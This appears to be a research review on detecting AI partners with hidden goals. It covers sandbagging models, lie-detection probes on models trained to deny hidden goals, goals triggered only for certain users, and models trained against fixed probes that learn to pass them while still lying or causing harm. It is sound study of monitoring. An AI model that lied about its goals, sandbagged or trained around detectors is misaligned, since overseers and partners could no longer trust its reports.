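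Part of the difficulty is that the two kinds of model have much in common. Taylor and Bloom point out that password-locking has the same structure as ordinary failure to show one's full ability, since in both cases the model would do better in other circumstances. In a further experiment that supports this, the researchers added random noise to the weights of Cedar and Oak, which sometimes improves a sandbagger's performance by disrupting whatever holds it back. The improvement depended mostly on how far a model scored below the original Llama (correlation 0.74), and the pattern was similar with and without the password. The method measured how much a model was underperforming but could not identify the cause.

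The cause of a model's poor performance can still matter. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that developers should want to know about sandbagging even when they can remove it, because it could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. An agent choosing partners has a similar reason to care, because it will deal with them in situations that training didn't cover.

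An agent that is not allowed to train a copy of its partner is in the same position as the blue team in phase one. Many outside testers are also in this position, because they do not always have access to training, as the AI Security Institute notes.

Suppose an agent is allowed to train a copy of its partner but will then deal with the original. Training the copy doesn't change the original, so the agent can use it only as a test. If the copy keeps more agreements after being trained on an example of keeping one, the original may have been planning to break agreements, or the copy may simply have learned from the example, as Baobab seems to have done with the science questions.

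Removing a disposition through training could replace detecting it only if both sides agreed to let the trained copies act for them. Each side would then need to know much less about what the other was originally like. This differs from program equilibrium, where players do not rewrite each other's programs. It would also work only if the training covered every situation in which the exploiter would defect, which training Oak on other tasks failed to do. Taylor and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model could behave well during training and keep its old disposition for later.

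The training could also harm an honest agent. Making an innocent model better at chemistry does it no harm, but an honest cooperator has to limit its cooperation to partners that cooperate back. Training on examples of cooperation could make it cooperate with everyone, including exploiters, and a dishonest partner running the training would have an incentive to aim for that. An honest agent could therefore reasonably refuse to let a stranger train its copy, so its refusal would be poor evidence that it had something to hide.

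## Can a probe tell whether a model is lying about its goal?

An agent that cannot train a copy of its partner can still ask the partner about its goals. A hidden exploiter would usually have to lie, so a detector that recognised the lie from the model's activations would expose it. Two studies from 2026 tested such detectors, and their results seem to conflict. In June, Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute reported in *Did you lie?* that probes which caught most lies by models told to lie did much worse on models trained to lie. In October, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tested new probes in *Telling FIBS* on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the June study, and reported AUROCs above 0.90 on five of the eight.

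### One denial, two models

Both studies count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, so the words alone cannot show whether a model is lying. Suppose two models each deny having a hidden goal of promoting a company called Bird Labs. If training gave the goal to only one of them, that model is lying and the other is telling the truth, even if their replies match word for word. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on this case. They first removed the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same form, which left a reader no way to tell the lies from the honest denials. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

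However, training a model to say something false doesn't by itself make it a liar, so Cooney and colleagues objected to using AuditBench to test lie detectors. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words as a reflex. According to Cooney and colleagues, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that researchers often cannot tell such a reflex from a strategic lie. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the argument with a stick insect, which gives observers a false belief without planning to.

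They also report Smith and colleagues' points that a model playing a role may represent itself as acting, and that a prompt can change what a model believes. For instance, a model told to act as a drug company's spokesman may blame a recall on faulty packaging because it has accepted that story for the length of the conversation. Its statement may not be a lie, even though it contradicts what the model would say elsewhere.

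These distinctions matter less to a prospective partner than to a researcher testing a detector, because a model that defects by reflex does as much damage as one that planned to. But Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model with a harmful goal that it isn't aware enough of to report honestly, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag such a model.

### Checking what a model believes

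Hollinsworth and colleagues accept several kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The fact may appear clearly in the conversation, for instance in the result of a search the model has just run. The model may assert it consistently under a neutral prompt and contradict it only under pressure. Or the model may have needed to learn it to do well in training. When the conversation itself exposes a lie, anyone can label it without knowing anything about the model, so researchers can collect many such examples. Lies about a hidden goal are harder to label because the evidence is in the model's training.

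Cooney and colleagues looked for the belief in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it replies. One of their models assumes that every user is a woman. When a user asked about this, the model wrote in its chain of thought that it did know her gender and should deny knowing it, then denied it in its reply. The researchers discarded any reply whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief.

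The researchers had also trained the models on reasoning of this kind, so a model might only have been repeating it. They therefore gave the models unfamiliar tasks on which the belief would make a difference. One task was to translate a user's account of a trip to a bakery into French, where the ending of a verb reveals whether the speaker is a man or a woman. Across such tasks, the gender models acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and in 78% when built on the newer Qwen 3.6 27B. Models trained to do badly at maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. These results are fairly good evidence that the beliefs extend beyond the training examples, but they do not show that the belief was active in every reply the researchers labelled a lie.

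Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already lie detection, so researchers can test new detectors only on lies that some other method has exposed. Similarly, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning. Neither test would include a hidden exploiter that never wrote down its plan.

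Asking a model directly is no substitute for this checking. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, the base model for AuditBench and for the replication of the 2025 auditing game. With nothing implanted, it falsely confessed on four of them, including one confession to having a hidden objective. For four of the AuditBench behaviours, it also claimed to have the behaviour in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to questions about it, compared with 0% to 2.5% for the two Qwen models.

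### Lying on instruction and lying after training

To test prompted lying, Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again under prompts that encouraged honesty or lying. The 64 lying prompts used pressure, roleplay or direct instruction, and half also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged. The researchers ran this test on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion weights.

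The 13 trained models cover seven hidden behaviours. Four, including inventing citations, are adapted from AuditBench. In two others, the model assumes that the user is a woman or that the user is a man, and in the last it underperforms on maths questions asked in English. For each behaviour, the researchers wrote instructions that described it and told the model to deny it. They recorded the model's replies under those instructions, had another model make small corrections, and then trained the original model to give the same replies without the instructions. They did this with both Qwen models and left out one version that did not lie consistently.

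Three of the four detectors used activations or output probabilities. The table gives median balanced accuracy, with the AUROC in brackets. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly classified as honest, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | What it measures | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations across the whole reply | 0.85 (0.91) | 0.52 (0.75) |
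| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 (0.87) | 0.65 (0.75) |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 (0.93) | 0.50 (0.62) |

Every detector did better on the more capable of the 31 prompted models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. All of these models had been told to lie, which limits how encouraging the trend is for agents that expect to deal with increasingly capable partners.

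The fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro acting as a judge, read the model's reasoning as well as its reply. It scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had kept only lies where the reasoning revealed what the model believed. A partner that can hide its reasoning, or learn to leave its plans out of it, would be harder to judge this way.

To find out why the other scores fell, Cooney and colleagues put the gender instructions in the prompt of a Qwen model without the gender training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on this model, so its drop on the trained gender models seems to come from the training rather than the subject of the lie. The other two detectors were close to chance even on the prompted model. They had learned to recognise false answers to factual questions, which apparently didn't help them detect a secret about the user.

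On the trained models, the Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was barely above chance because its cut-off was in the wrong place. The researchers had set it so that 1% of ordinary chat replies would trigger the probe. They also found a cut-off problem when they replicated the original work on this probe, which reported catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. After they corrected how the released code set the cut-off, the probe caught 73.2%. An agent has no labelled lies from a new partner, so it would have to choose a cut-off from other data and could make the same mistake.

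### What detectors learn from examples

A probe trained on prompted lies may learn to recognise the prompt. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models as they answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to give false answers. The probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.998. But in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had ignored the instruction and answered correctly, and the probes scored these examples just like the successful lies. The probes had therefore learned to detect an instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention to follow it. A model with a trained-in goal receives no such instruction, which may be one reason probes trained on prompted lies do badly on it.

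Kumar then had the models answer in eight different styles, including those of a pirate, a child, a robot and Shakespeare. On the largest model, which has 27 billion weights, the probe did no better than chance. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the average AUROC on the other four recovered to 0.983, so the failure had little to do with the limits of probes as such. An agent could protect itself in the same way against partners with unusual ways of speaking if its training data were varied enough, although Kumar showed this only for prompted lying.

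Changing the kind of lie lowered probe performance more than changing the style did. A probe trained on instructed falsehoods had an AUROC of 0.147 on cases where the 27-billion-parameter model contradicted its own belief, so it usually ranked the honest answer as the more deceptive one. Kumar also found that a probe restricted to the single direction in which the activations vary most had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80, while one that used five such directions exceeded 0.90 on every model. This suggests that a detector should combine several signals.

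Hopkins and colleagues, working in research programmes run by Anthropic and MATS, trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. The training data had about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings, such as flattering a user, pretending to be bad at chess and giving a false reason for an answer. On kinds of lie that appeared in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Training on more kinds of lie did not close the gap. Detection carried over between settings that looked alike, for example from one false claim of inability to another, which suggests that the models had learned to recognise the settings rather than lying itself.

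The labels were unreliable. About a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information, as did 46% of those for one kind of flattery. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, a series of examples taught a model that the starred option was correct. It then chose a wrong starred option and justified the choice by discussing the subject of the question. If the part of the network that produced the explanation had no information about the star, the model was making up a reason without concealing anything, and training on its own reports could not teach it to give the real cause. The same could be true of a model that has no information about why it favours or exploits certain partners.

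In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric held a competition called Aletheia's Quest, in which 19 teams built lie detectors for three families of models. EleutherAI, a research group, led for most of the month. Its black-box detector, built around a small model that checked the tested model's claims, had an average AUROC of 0.926. Adding white-box signals raised this only to 0.945. Another team beat both scores on the last day, with about 0.95 and 0.97. EleutherAI's probes were so unreliable on new data that it let its one activation probe affect a verdict only when the tested model had used tools and made no factual claims to check. Each of the five linear probes it tested afterwards gave reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

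The black-box detectors probably did so well because most of the lies were about factual questions that the checking model could also answer. EleutherAI demonstrated this with 120 trivia questions, half of which the suspect model could answer. The suspect gave the same reply to all 120, that it did not know, so the lies were worded exactly like the truthful replies. Three other models still detected the lies, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, because models learn from similar texts and a question that one can answer is usually one that another can answer too. When the false denial was about the suspect itself rather than the outside world, detection fell to chance. A partner's hidden goal belongs to this harder category, because an inspecting agent cannot check the answer against its own knowledge.

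### The larger probes and what they caught

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a lie that can be identified from the conversation itself. Many begin with an honest or a deceptive answer and continue with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", to which the model replies yes or no. The collection includes all four combinations of first answer and reply, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting that the first answer was deceptive. They estimate that only 0.74% of the labels are wrong, far fewer than Hopkins and colleagues had to change.

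The probes read activations from six layers. The largest, the axial probe, is a network of about 7.6 million weights that combines information across layers and words. To test a denial, the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the model's answer, once as "yes" and once as "no". The score is the difference between the two probe scores, so anything about the conversation that raises both equally, such as an odd style, should cancel out.

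The test used Qwen 3.6 27B models with eight hidden behaviours, which the paper calls goals. Each model answered questions about its own behaviour and about behaviours that only the other models had. Denying its own behaviour counted as lying, and denying another model's counted as honest. The researchers removed the reasoning before scoring. They trained a separate probe for each model by running the FIBS transcripts through that model, so an agent would have to train a new probe for each new partner and would need access to that partner's weights to do it.

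The table compares the axial probe with self-report, a simpler method that uses the model's own answer probabilities. "Lies caught" is the share of lies detected when about 2% of honest denials trigger a false alarm.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting Bird Labs to enterprise users | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
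| Protecting animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assuming the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assuming the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforming at maths | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The probe's median AUROC is 0.91, but at a 2% false-alarm rate it caught a median of only 40% of lies. If an agent judged each partner on one such answer, it would accept 98% of honest partners and 60% of liars, a ratio too low for cooperation in any population. To catch more liars, the agent could accept more false alarms or ask more questions, although if the probe misses one of a model's lies, it may well miss others. The cut-offs also came from each model's own honest answers, which an agent would not have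 for an unfamiliar partner.

The probes did well on other lies that the transcript does not expose. In one test, a model gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question ten times out of ten, then received a hint pointing to a different answer. If it switched to the hinted answer and later claimed that it would have chosen that answer without the hint, it was lying. On most of the larger models, the axial probe's AUROC was close to 1. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on Chinese models' answers to politically sensitive questions, and AUROCs were at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This test used only the most clearly false and most clearly truthful answers, which excluded more than 80% of the answers.

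The probes can also monitor an agent while it works. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office tasks, the researchers gave agents a harmless task and secret instructions to carry out a second, harmful one. After each action, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not requested, and used the probes to score its activations. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. A partner might allow this monitoring during a shared project even if it refused a long examination beforehand. But these agents were told to misbehave, so the result is closer to the prompted half of the June study than to its trained half.

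### Why the October scores were higher

In an appendix, Hollinsworth and colleagues compare their axial probe with the older Did-You-Lie probe on the seven behaviours from the June study. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. It scored higher by about 0.17 on the behaviours adapted from AuditBench and 0.12 on the gender models, but slightly lower on the maths model.

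The two studies differed in many ways. The June probe was trained on a model's honest and dishonest answers about which country a famous city is in, and it used one layer at one word. The October probe was trained on FIBS and used six layers and many words. Hollinsworth and colleagues also wrote some new questions, chose different honest answers for comparison, and used only one of the two Qwen models. For this comparison they left the models' reasoning in place, although the models often state the hidden goal there. With the reasoning removed and the follow-up question added, as in the table, the median over the same seven models is 0.90, so reading the stated goal cannot be the whole explanation.

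To separate the effects of some of these changes, the researchers trained simple linear probes on FIBS, each using one layer. The probes' median AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The larger probe accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.19 improvement at the best layer and all of it at the worst. The researchers identified the best layer from its results on the test itself, so the new data, questions and comparison answers together contribute at most about 0.11. They did not separate these further.

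Other results make it doubtful that the probe's size made the difference. In the test without reasoning, averaging six simple linear probes, with about 31,000 weights in total, gave a median AUROC of 0.90, almost the same as the axial probe. Using several layers, or comparing the scores for "yes" and "no", may account for most of the performance. Variety in the training data is not clearly responsible either. On SHADE-Arena, adding more transcripts kept improving the probes, but once there were 15,000, drawing them from more of the 28 sources made almost no difference. This agrees with what Hopkins and colleagues found when they combined kinds of lie.

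The studies also report different measures. Catching 40% of lies while clearing 98% of honest answers gives a balanced accuracy of 0.69, not far above the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. The comparison is rough because the studies set their cut-offs differently, and a looser cut-off would raise the October figure. The new probes ranked lies much better than the old ones did, but neither study has a detector that an agent could rely on to clear a partner. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools, from a strong hope, that they will justify confident claims about what a model believes. The October results support the weak hope but, for most of the eight models, not the strong one.

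### Reading the model's own answer probabilities

Self-report did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908, and it needs no training data or activations. After a denial, the researchers ask the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "no" and "yes". Even if the model nearly always answers yes, it may give "no" a somewhat higher probability when it has lied than when it has told the truth.

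Self-report and the probe each did better on four of the eight models, sometimes by a wide margin. Self-report caught 74% of the lies told by the model that assumes the user is a woman, while the probe caught 48%. On the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, self-report caught 7% and the probe 42%. An agent might therefore gain from using both, but it could not tell in advance which one to trust with a particular partner. When asked whether the model had responded truthfully, an activation oracle had a median AUROC of 0.94, though it used activations from every layer and takes far more compute to run.

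A partner could share these probabilities without handing over its weights, which would make inspection much easier to agree on. But it could also falsify them, unless the inspecting agent ran the model itself. The method also does not work everywhere. In Aletheia's Quest, a baseline that asked the suspect model to evaluate itself had an average AUROC of 0.51, though the models were different and the test was mostly about facts. How well a model's probabilities reveal its lies seems to depend heavily on the model and on how the question is asked.

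### The model that underperforms at maths

The probe, self-report and the activation oracle all did worst on the model that deliberately fails maths questions. The oracle had an AUROC of 0.80 there and caught only 6% of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't fully believe it has the behaviour when someone simply asks about it. In its reasoning, it tends to write that it is trained to underperform, whereas the gender models write that they know the user's gender.

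To test this, the researchers first gave the model a maths question, left its wrong answer in the conversation, and only then asked about its goal. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. It also rose on the other seven models, though usually by much less. The researchers conclude that the example made the model believe it had the goal, and that the probe had been working correctly all along.

The example may instead have made the lie easier to detect without changing what the model believed about itself. Once the wrong answer is in the conversation, the denial contradicts something the model has just done, and the probes had been trained on lies that contradict the conversation. It is also risky to explain a missed lie by saying that the model did not believe it was lying. The researchers had counted these denials as lies because the model's reasoning seemed to show that belief. If a detector's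 failure to flag a lie can overturn that evidence, it is hard to say what result would show that the detector was wrong.

The result still suggests that an agent could inspect a partner by putting it in a situation that brings out the suspected behaviour and then asking about it. But an agent that knew how to bring out a partner's readiness to defect would have little need for a deception probe, because it could observe the defection directly.

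### A goal that is active for only some users

In the seven models from the June study, the goal is supposed to be present in every conversation, so denying it is always a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the Bird Labs model to have its goal in only some conversations. The last line of its prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer or a free-tier user. When enterprise customers ask about graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, the model steers them towards renting the chips from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider. It gives free users ordinary advice.

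One copy of the original model received written instructions to promote Bird Labs and deny doing so, but only when the prompt said "enterprise". A second copy, which never saw those instructions, learned to match the first copy's reasoning and replies in both settings, so its goal is stored in its weights, not its prompt. In tests, the second copy recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 conversations with enterprise customers about these chips and in none of 159 with free users. When an interrogator asked, it always denied having a hidden goal, in both settings.

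For enterprise customers, the probe caught 240 of 255 lies (94%), with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. For free users, it flagged only 2% of the same kind of denial, no more than it would flag among honest answers. These denials still tended to score somewhat higher than honest answers about other goals (AUROC 0.745), but rarely high enough to be flagged.

Hollinsworth and colleagues do not regard the 2% as a failure, because they interpret the free-tier line as activating a different persona, which has no hidden goal and may be said to believe that it has none. On this view, its denial is honest and the probe is right not to flag it. Yet the weights are identical in both settings, and the same model will mislead the next enterprise customer who asks about chips. A lie detector tests what a model believes in the current conversation, so it can miss what the model would do in others, which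 is part of its disposition. If an agent questioned this model as a free user, it would be wrong to trust the model even though the answer was truthful.

Asking a model in one setting about its goal in another might not help. The researchers had taught the model a password that makes it reveal its goal. The password worked in 99 of 100 conversations with enterprise customers but in only 1 of 100 with free users. This shows that a model can have a goal in one setting and be almost unable to report it in another. But the researchers trained the model to behave this way, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen without such training.

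An agent that could write the prompt could easily catch this model, because there are only two labels to try, but a real exploiter's trigger could be much harder to guess. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that probing a model while its harmful persona is inactive may reveal no risk. They say that using probes to clear models before release will require a better understanding of how these personas work.

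## What happens to a detector when models are trained against it

The researchers in the previous section trained models to lie, but not to lower a probe's score while lying. Someone building a hidden exploiter would have good reason to train for both, and an honest developer might also train on a probe's score in the hope of making a model safer. Models trained against a fixed detector can learn to pass it while keeping the behaviour it targets. A probe's accuracy on models that weren't trained against it, such as the eight in the October study, is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on models that were.

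### Fixed and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a September study from Zurich and Tübingen, compares probes that stay fixed during training with probes that are updated as the model changes. The researchers started with Mistral 7B, which rarely refuses harmful requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. They trained a probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies from an existing dataset. At each training step, the model wrote replies to 16 prompts, the probe scored the activations, and the researchers adjusted the model's weights to lower the scores. A penalty discouraged changes in how the model handled ordinary requests.

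In one version of the experiment, the probe never changed. In another, the researchers refitted it after every step by running the same 1,500 labelled replies through the updated model and adjusting the probe to the new activations. In a third, they discarded the probe after every step and trained a new one. They also ran each version with a set of 16 probes, any one of which could flag a reply. The table gives the average harmfulness of the models' answers to 40 harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

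| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One fixed probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One probe, refitted after each step | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| One probe, replaced after each step | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 fixed probes | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 probes, refitted after each step | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 16 probes, replaced after each step | 0.05 | 0.22 |

With fixed probes, the training signal fell to zero even though the models still gave harmful answers much of the time. When the probes were updated as the model changed, the same kind of signal removed most of the harm. Refitting the old probes and replacing them both worked, so the improvement came from matching the probes to the model's current activations.

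A low score did not always mean good behaviour. The models trained against refitted probes openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one explained that a "bomb" dish is an exceptionally tasty one and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies, especially Mistral's, were broken or repetitive text. The training penalised harmful content but did not reward proper refusals.

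The results on honesty look more like a real improvement. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against refitted dishonesty probes and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one probe, and to 70% and 75% with two kinds of 16-probe set, though even the best version was still dishonest on a quarter of the prompts. The replies also stayed coherent. When told to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a retrained one replied that the animal was real.

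The reduction in harmfulness was easy to undo. The researchers gave one of the safer Llama models further training on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, and its harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The standard Llama 3, which has conventional safety training, stayed at about 0.12 after the same training. A favourable reading of a partner may therefore become false once its owner updates it, even if the update has nothing to do with how it treats other agents.

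### What a fresh probe can still find

New linear probes worked about as well on models trained against refitted probes as on the original models. The researchers trained these new probes on the finished models to test whether the models had learned to defeat the tools that auditors depend on. Some people argue that, because of this risk, nobody should ever train models on interpretability tools. On harmfulness, the new probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. On dishonesty, they had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99.

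The models trained against fixed probes matter more here because, like a hidden exploiter, they had learned to pass the old probes while still being harmful. New probes detected harmfulness in them just as well, again with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. The old probes no longer worked, but the networks still represented harmful and harmless text differently, and the researchers could find that difference again using the labelled replies they already had.

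This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a fresh probe would expose an exploiter. In the main test the replies came from a dataset, so the probes detected harmful text that the model was reading, which it may represent differently from harm it is about to do. The honesty result is weaker evidence because the researchers refitted the probes throughout that training, so the fresh probes were applied to a model that had become more honest. On MASK, where the model lies under pressure, a fresh probe had an AUROC of only 0.69 to 0.72. The figure for the original model was 0.73, so training was not the main reason for the low score.

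An agent relying on a detector with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90 would also make many mistakes. In the earlier bell-curve example, an AUROC of 0.90 was barely enough for cooperators to do better than exploiters in an evenly split population. At 0.85, with the same pass rate of 90%, cooperators would need to make up about nine-tenths of the population to do better. The pressure in these experiments was mild, too. The harmfulness training lasted at most 50 steps, or about 800 replies, and the researchers leave open whether detection would survive stronger optimisation.

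### How sensitive a lie detector has to be

A detector can also influence a model indirectly, through the people who label its training data. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, imagine a developer with cheap labellers, who prefer a convincing lie to the truth, and expensive ones, who recognise lies. The developer runs a probe on every reply and sends those it flags to an expensive labeller, then trains the model on the labellers' preferences, as in ordinary RLHF.

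Cundy and Gleave, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, the model runs an app that has recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the model either reports the incident or denies it. The researchers simulated the labellers by assigning a reward of 2 to a lie that the detector misses, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie that it flags. If the truthful answer has reward Rₜ and the deceptive one has reward R_d, the labeller chooses the truthful one with probability

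exp(Rₜ) / [exp(Rₜ) + exp(R_d)].

The labeller therefore prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a flagged lie 12% of the time.

Let s be the detector's sensitivity, the share of lies it flags. A model that always lies, and cannot tell which lies the detector will miss, earns an average reward of 2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s. An honest model earns 1, so always lying earns more only if s is below one third. At a sensitivity of 65%, the lying model would earn only 0.05. On this calculation, even a mediocre detector should make honesty the better policy.

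How often the trained models lied depended on how many lies the detector caught. The researchers used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries several replies to each question and learns from the rewards. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the work, reports that when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the trained models gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time, and almost all of their lies passed the detector. When it caught more than 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. The summary's explanation is that a highly sensitive detector misses so few lies that the training data contain too few examples for a model to learn what the missed lies have in common.

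If that explanation is right, the sensitivity a detector needs depends on how efficiently the model learns. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model with access to the true rewards, the trained models generally lied more at the same sensitivity. They expect larger models to need fewer examples, which would raise the required sensitivity.

Two other choices by the developer affected honesty. Models trained with DPO, which does not let them try out new replies during training, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detector sensitivities. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a stronger penalty for departing from an honest starting model reduced deception from a peak of 95% to about 25%. An agent inspecting a finished partner controls none of these choices, and the builder of an exploiter would have no reason to favour honesty when making them.

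The same detector can therefore be good enough for one population and useless for another. If one answer decides whether an agent accepts a partner, a detector that flags 68% of lies and 0.1% of honest answers has an h/m of about 3.1 before any models are trained against it. That is just enough when half the population are cooperators. Against models that have learned to pass the detector, m is close to 1 and no share of cooperators is large enough.

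Changing the cut-off may recover some of a detector's accuracy after a model has been trained against it. Cundy and Gleave examined a model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies. The model lied in 93% of its replies, and nearly all of these lies scored below the cut-off, but many scored well above honest replies. A lower cut-off would have caught many of them but raised more false alarms. A model trained with DPO also had raised scores, although 85% of its replies were truthful, so a lower cut-off would have flagged many honest answers. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, and keeping an extra monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detector it was trained with.

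### Larger models and unfamiliar data

In July 2026, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues) extended the experiment to Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of replies that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was robust in the Llama family whenever the detector caught at least 80% of lies, though the researchers trained the largest model only once at each setting.

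The 14% may include some lies that the training detector would have flagged. The researchers used a single cut-off in the final test to compare all the models, and it probably flags fewer replies than the cut-off they used for labelling at 99% sensitivity.

Larger models were also more honest before any of this training. The smallest gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. In most of the experiments, the final deception rate depended about equally on how deceptive the model was just before reinforcement learning and how strongly the reward model favoured undetected lies. With less sensitive detectors, larger reward models favoured those lies more, but the greater honesty of the larger starting models outweighed this. The trend with size therefore offers little reassurance about a hidden exploiter, which would not start out honest.

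Detectors did much worse when they were trained on a different dataset from the task's. When set to catch 90% of deceptive replies, a detector trained on the same dataset as the task flagged 0.3% of honest Llama replies and 1.9% of honest Qwen replies. For detectors trained on other datasets, Hollinsworth and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. In a population split evenly between cooperators and exploiters, where cooperators test each partner once, those using the matched Qwen detector would earn about 1.44 on average and exploiters 1.10. With the worst Qwen detector trained on other data, cooperators would earn 1.12, because they would reject two thirds of their honest partners.

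A developer can reduce this problem by collecting examples from the task at hand, and may then need little further help from expensive labellers. In a cheaper version of the procedure, the researchers gave every flagged reply a low reward, whether or not it was a lie, and the trained models were about as honest as before.

### Refitting depends on correct labels

Retraining the detector on the trained models' activations restored detection in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, but in the scaling study by Hollinsworth and colleagues it left the share of undetected lies about the same. The results probably differed because the two kinds of training changed different things. In the first study, the networks' activations had shifted, but the labelled replies still covered the behaviour the probe was meant to detect. In the second, the lies themselves had probably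 changed, and the old examples used for retraining included few of the new kind.

New examples would help only if someone labelled them correctly, and this becomes harder as models adapt. Hollinsworth and colleagues had GPT-4o label 200 replies from a trained model, and it counted 57.5% as deceptive under the 2025 study's instructions and 74% under stricter ones. A person who reviewed the 33 disputed replies without seeing either label sided with the stricter instructions on 28 of them. On the original model, the stricter instructions were upheld in only 15 of 27 disputes. The older labels were therefore less reliable on the model that had trained under pressure to deceive than on the original.

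Labels can also miss a kind of lie from the start. Most of the deceptive replies the researchers collected came from models instructed to deceive, but a few hundred arose without such instructions. The detector flagged only 9% of these for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Some differed so little from the truthful answers that calling them lies is questionable, so the detector may be better than these figures suggest. A developer who wanted to catch such replies would first have to decide which of them count as deceptive.

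A developer is still in a far better position than an agent that meets the finished model once. The developer can refit the detector after every change to the model, so the model is never trained against the same detector for long. The developer can also collect new replies, pay people to check them, compare the model with earlier versions and abandon a training run that goes wrong. The agent may have a published detector that its partner's builder trained against months earlier. With only one reading, the agent has no chance to notice that the detector has failed and try again.

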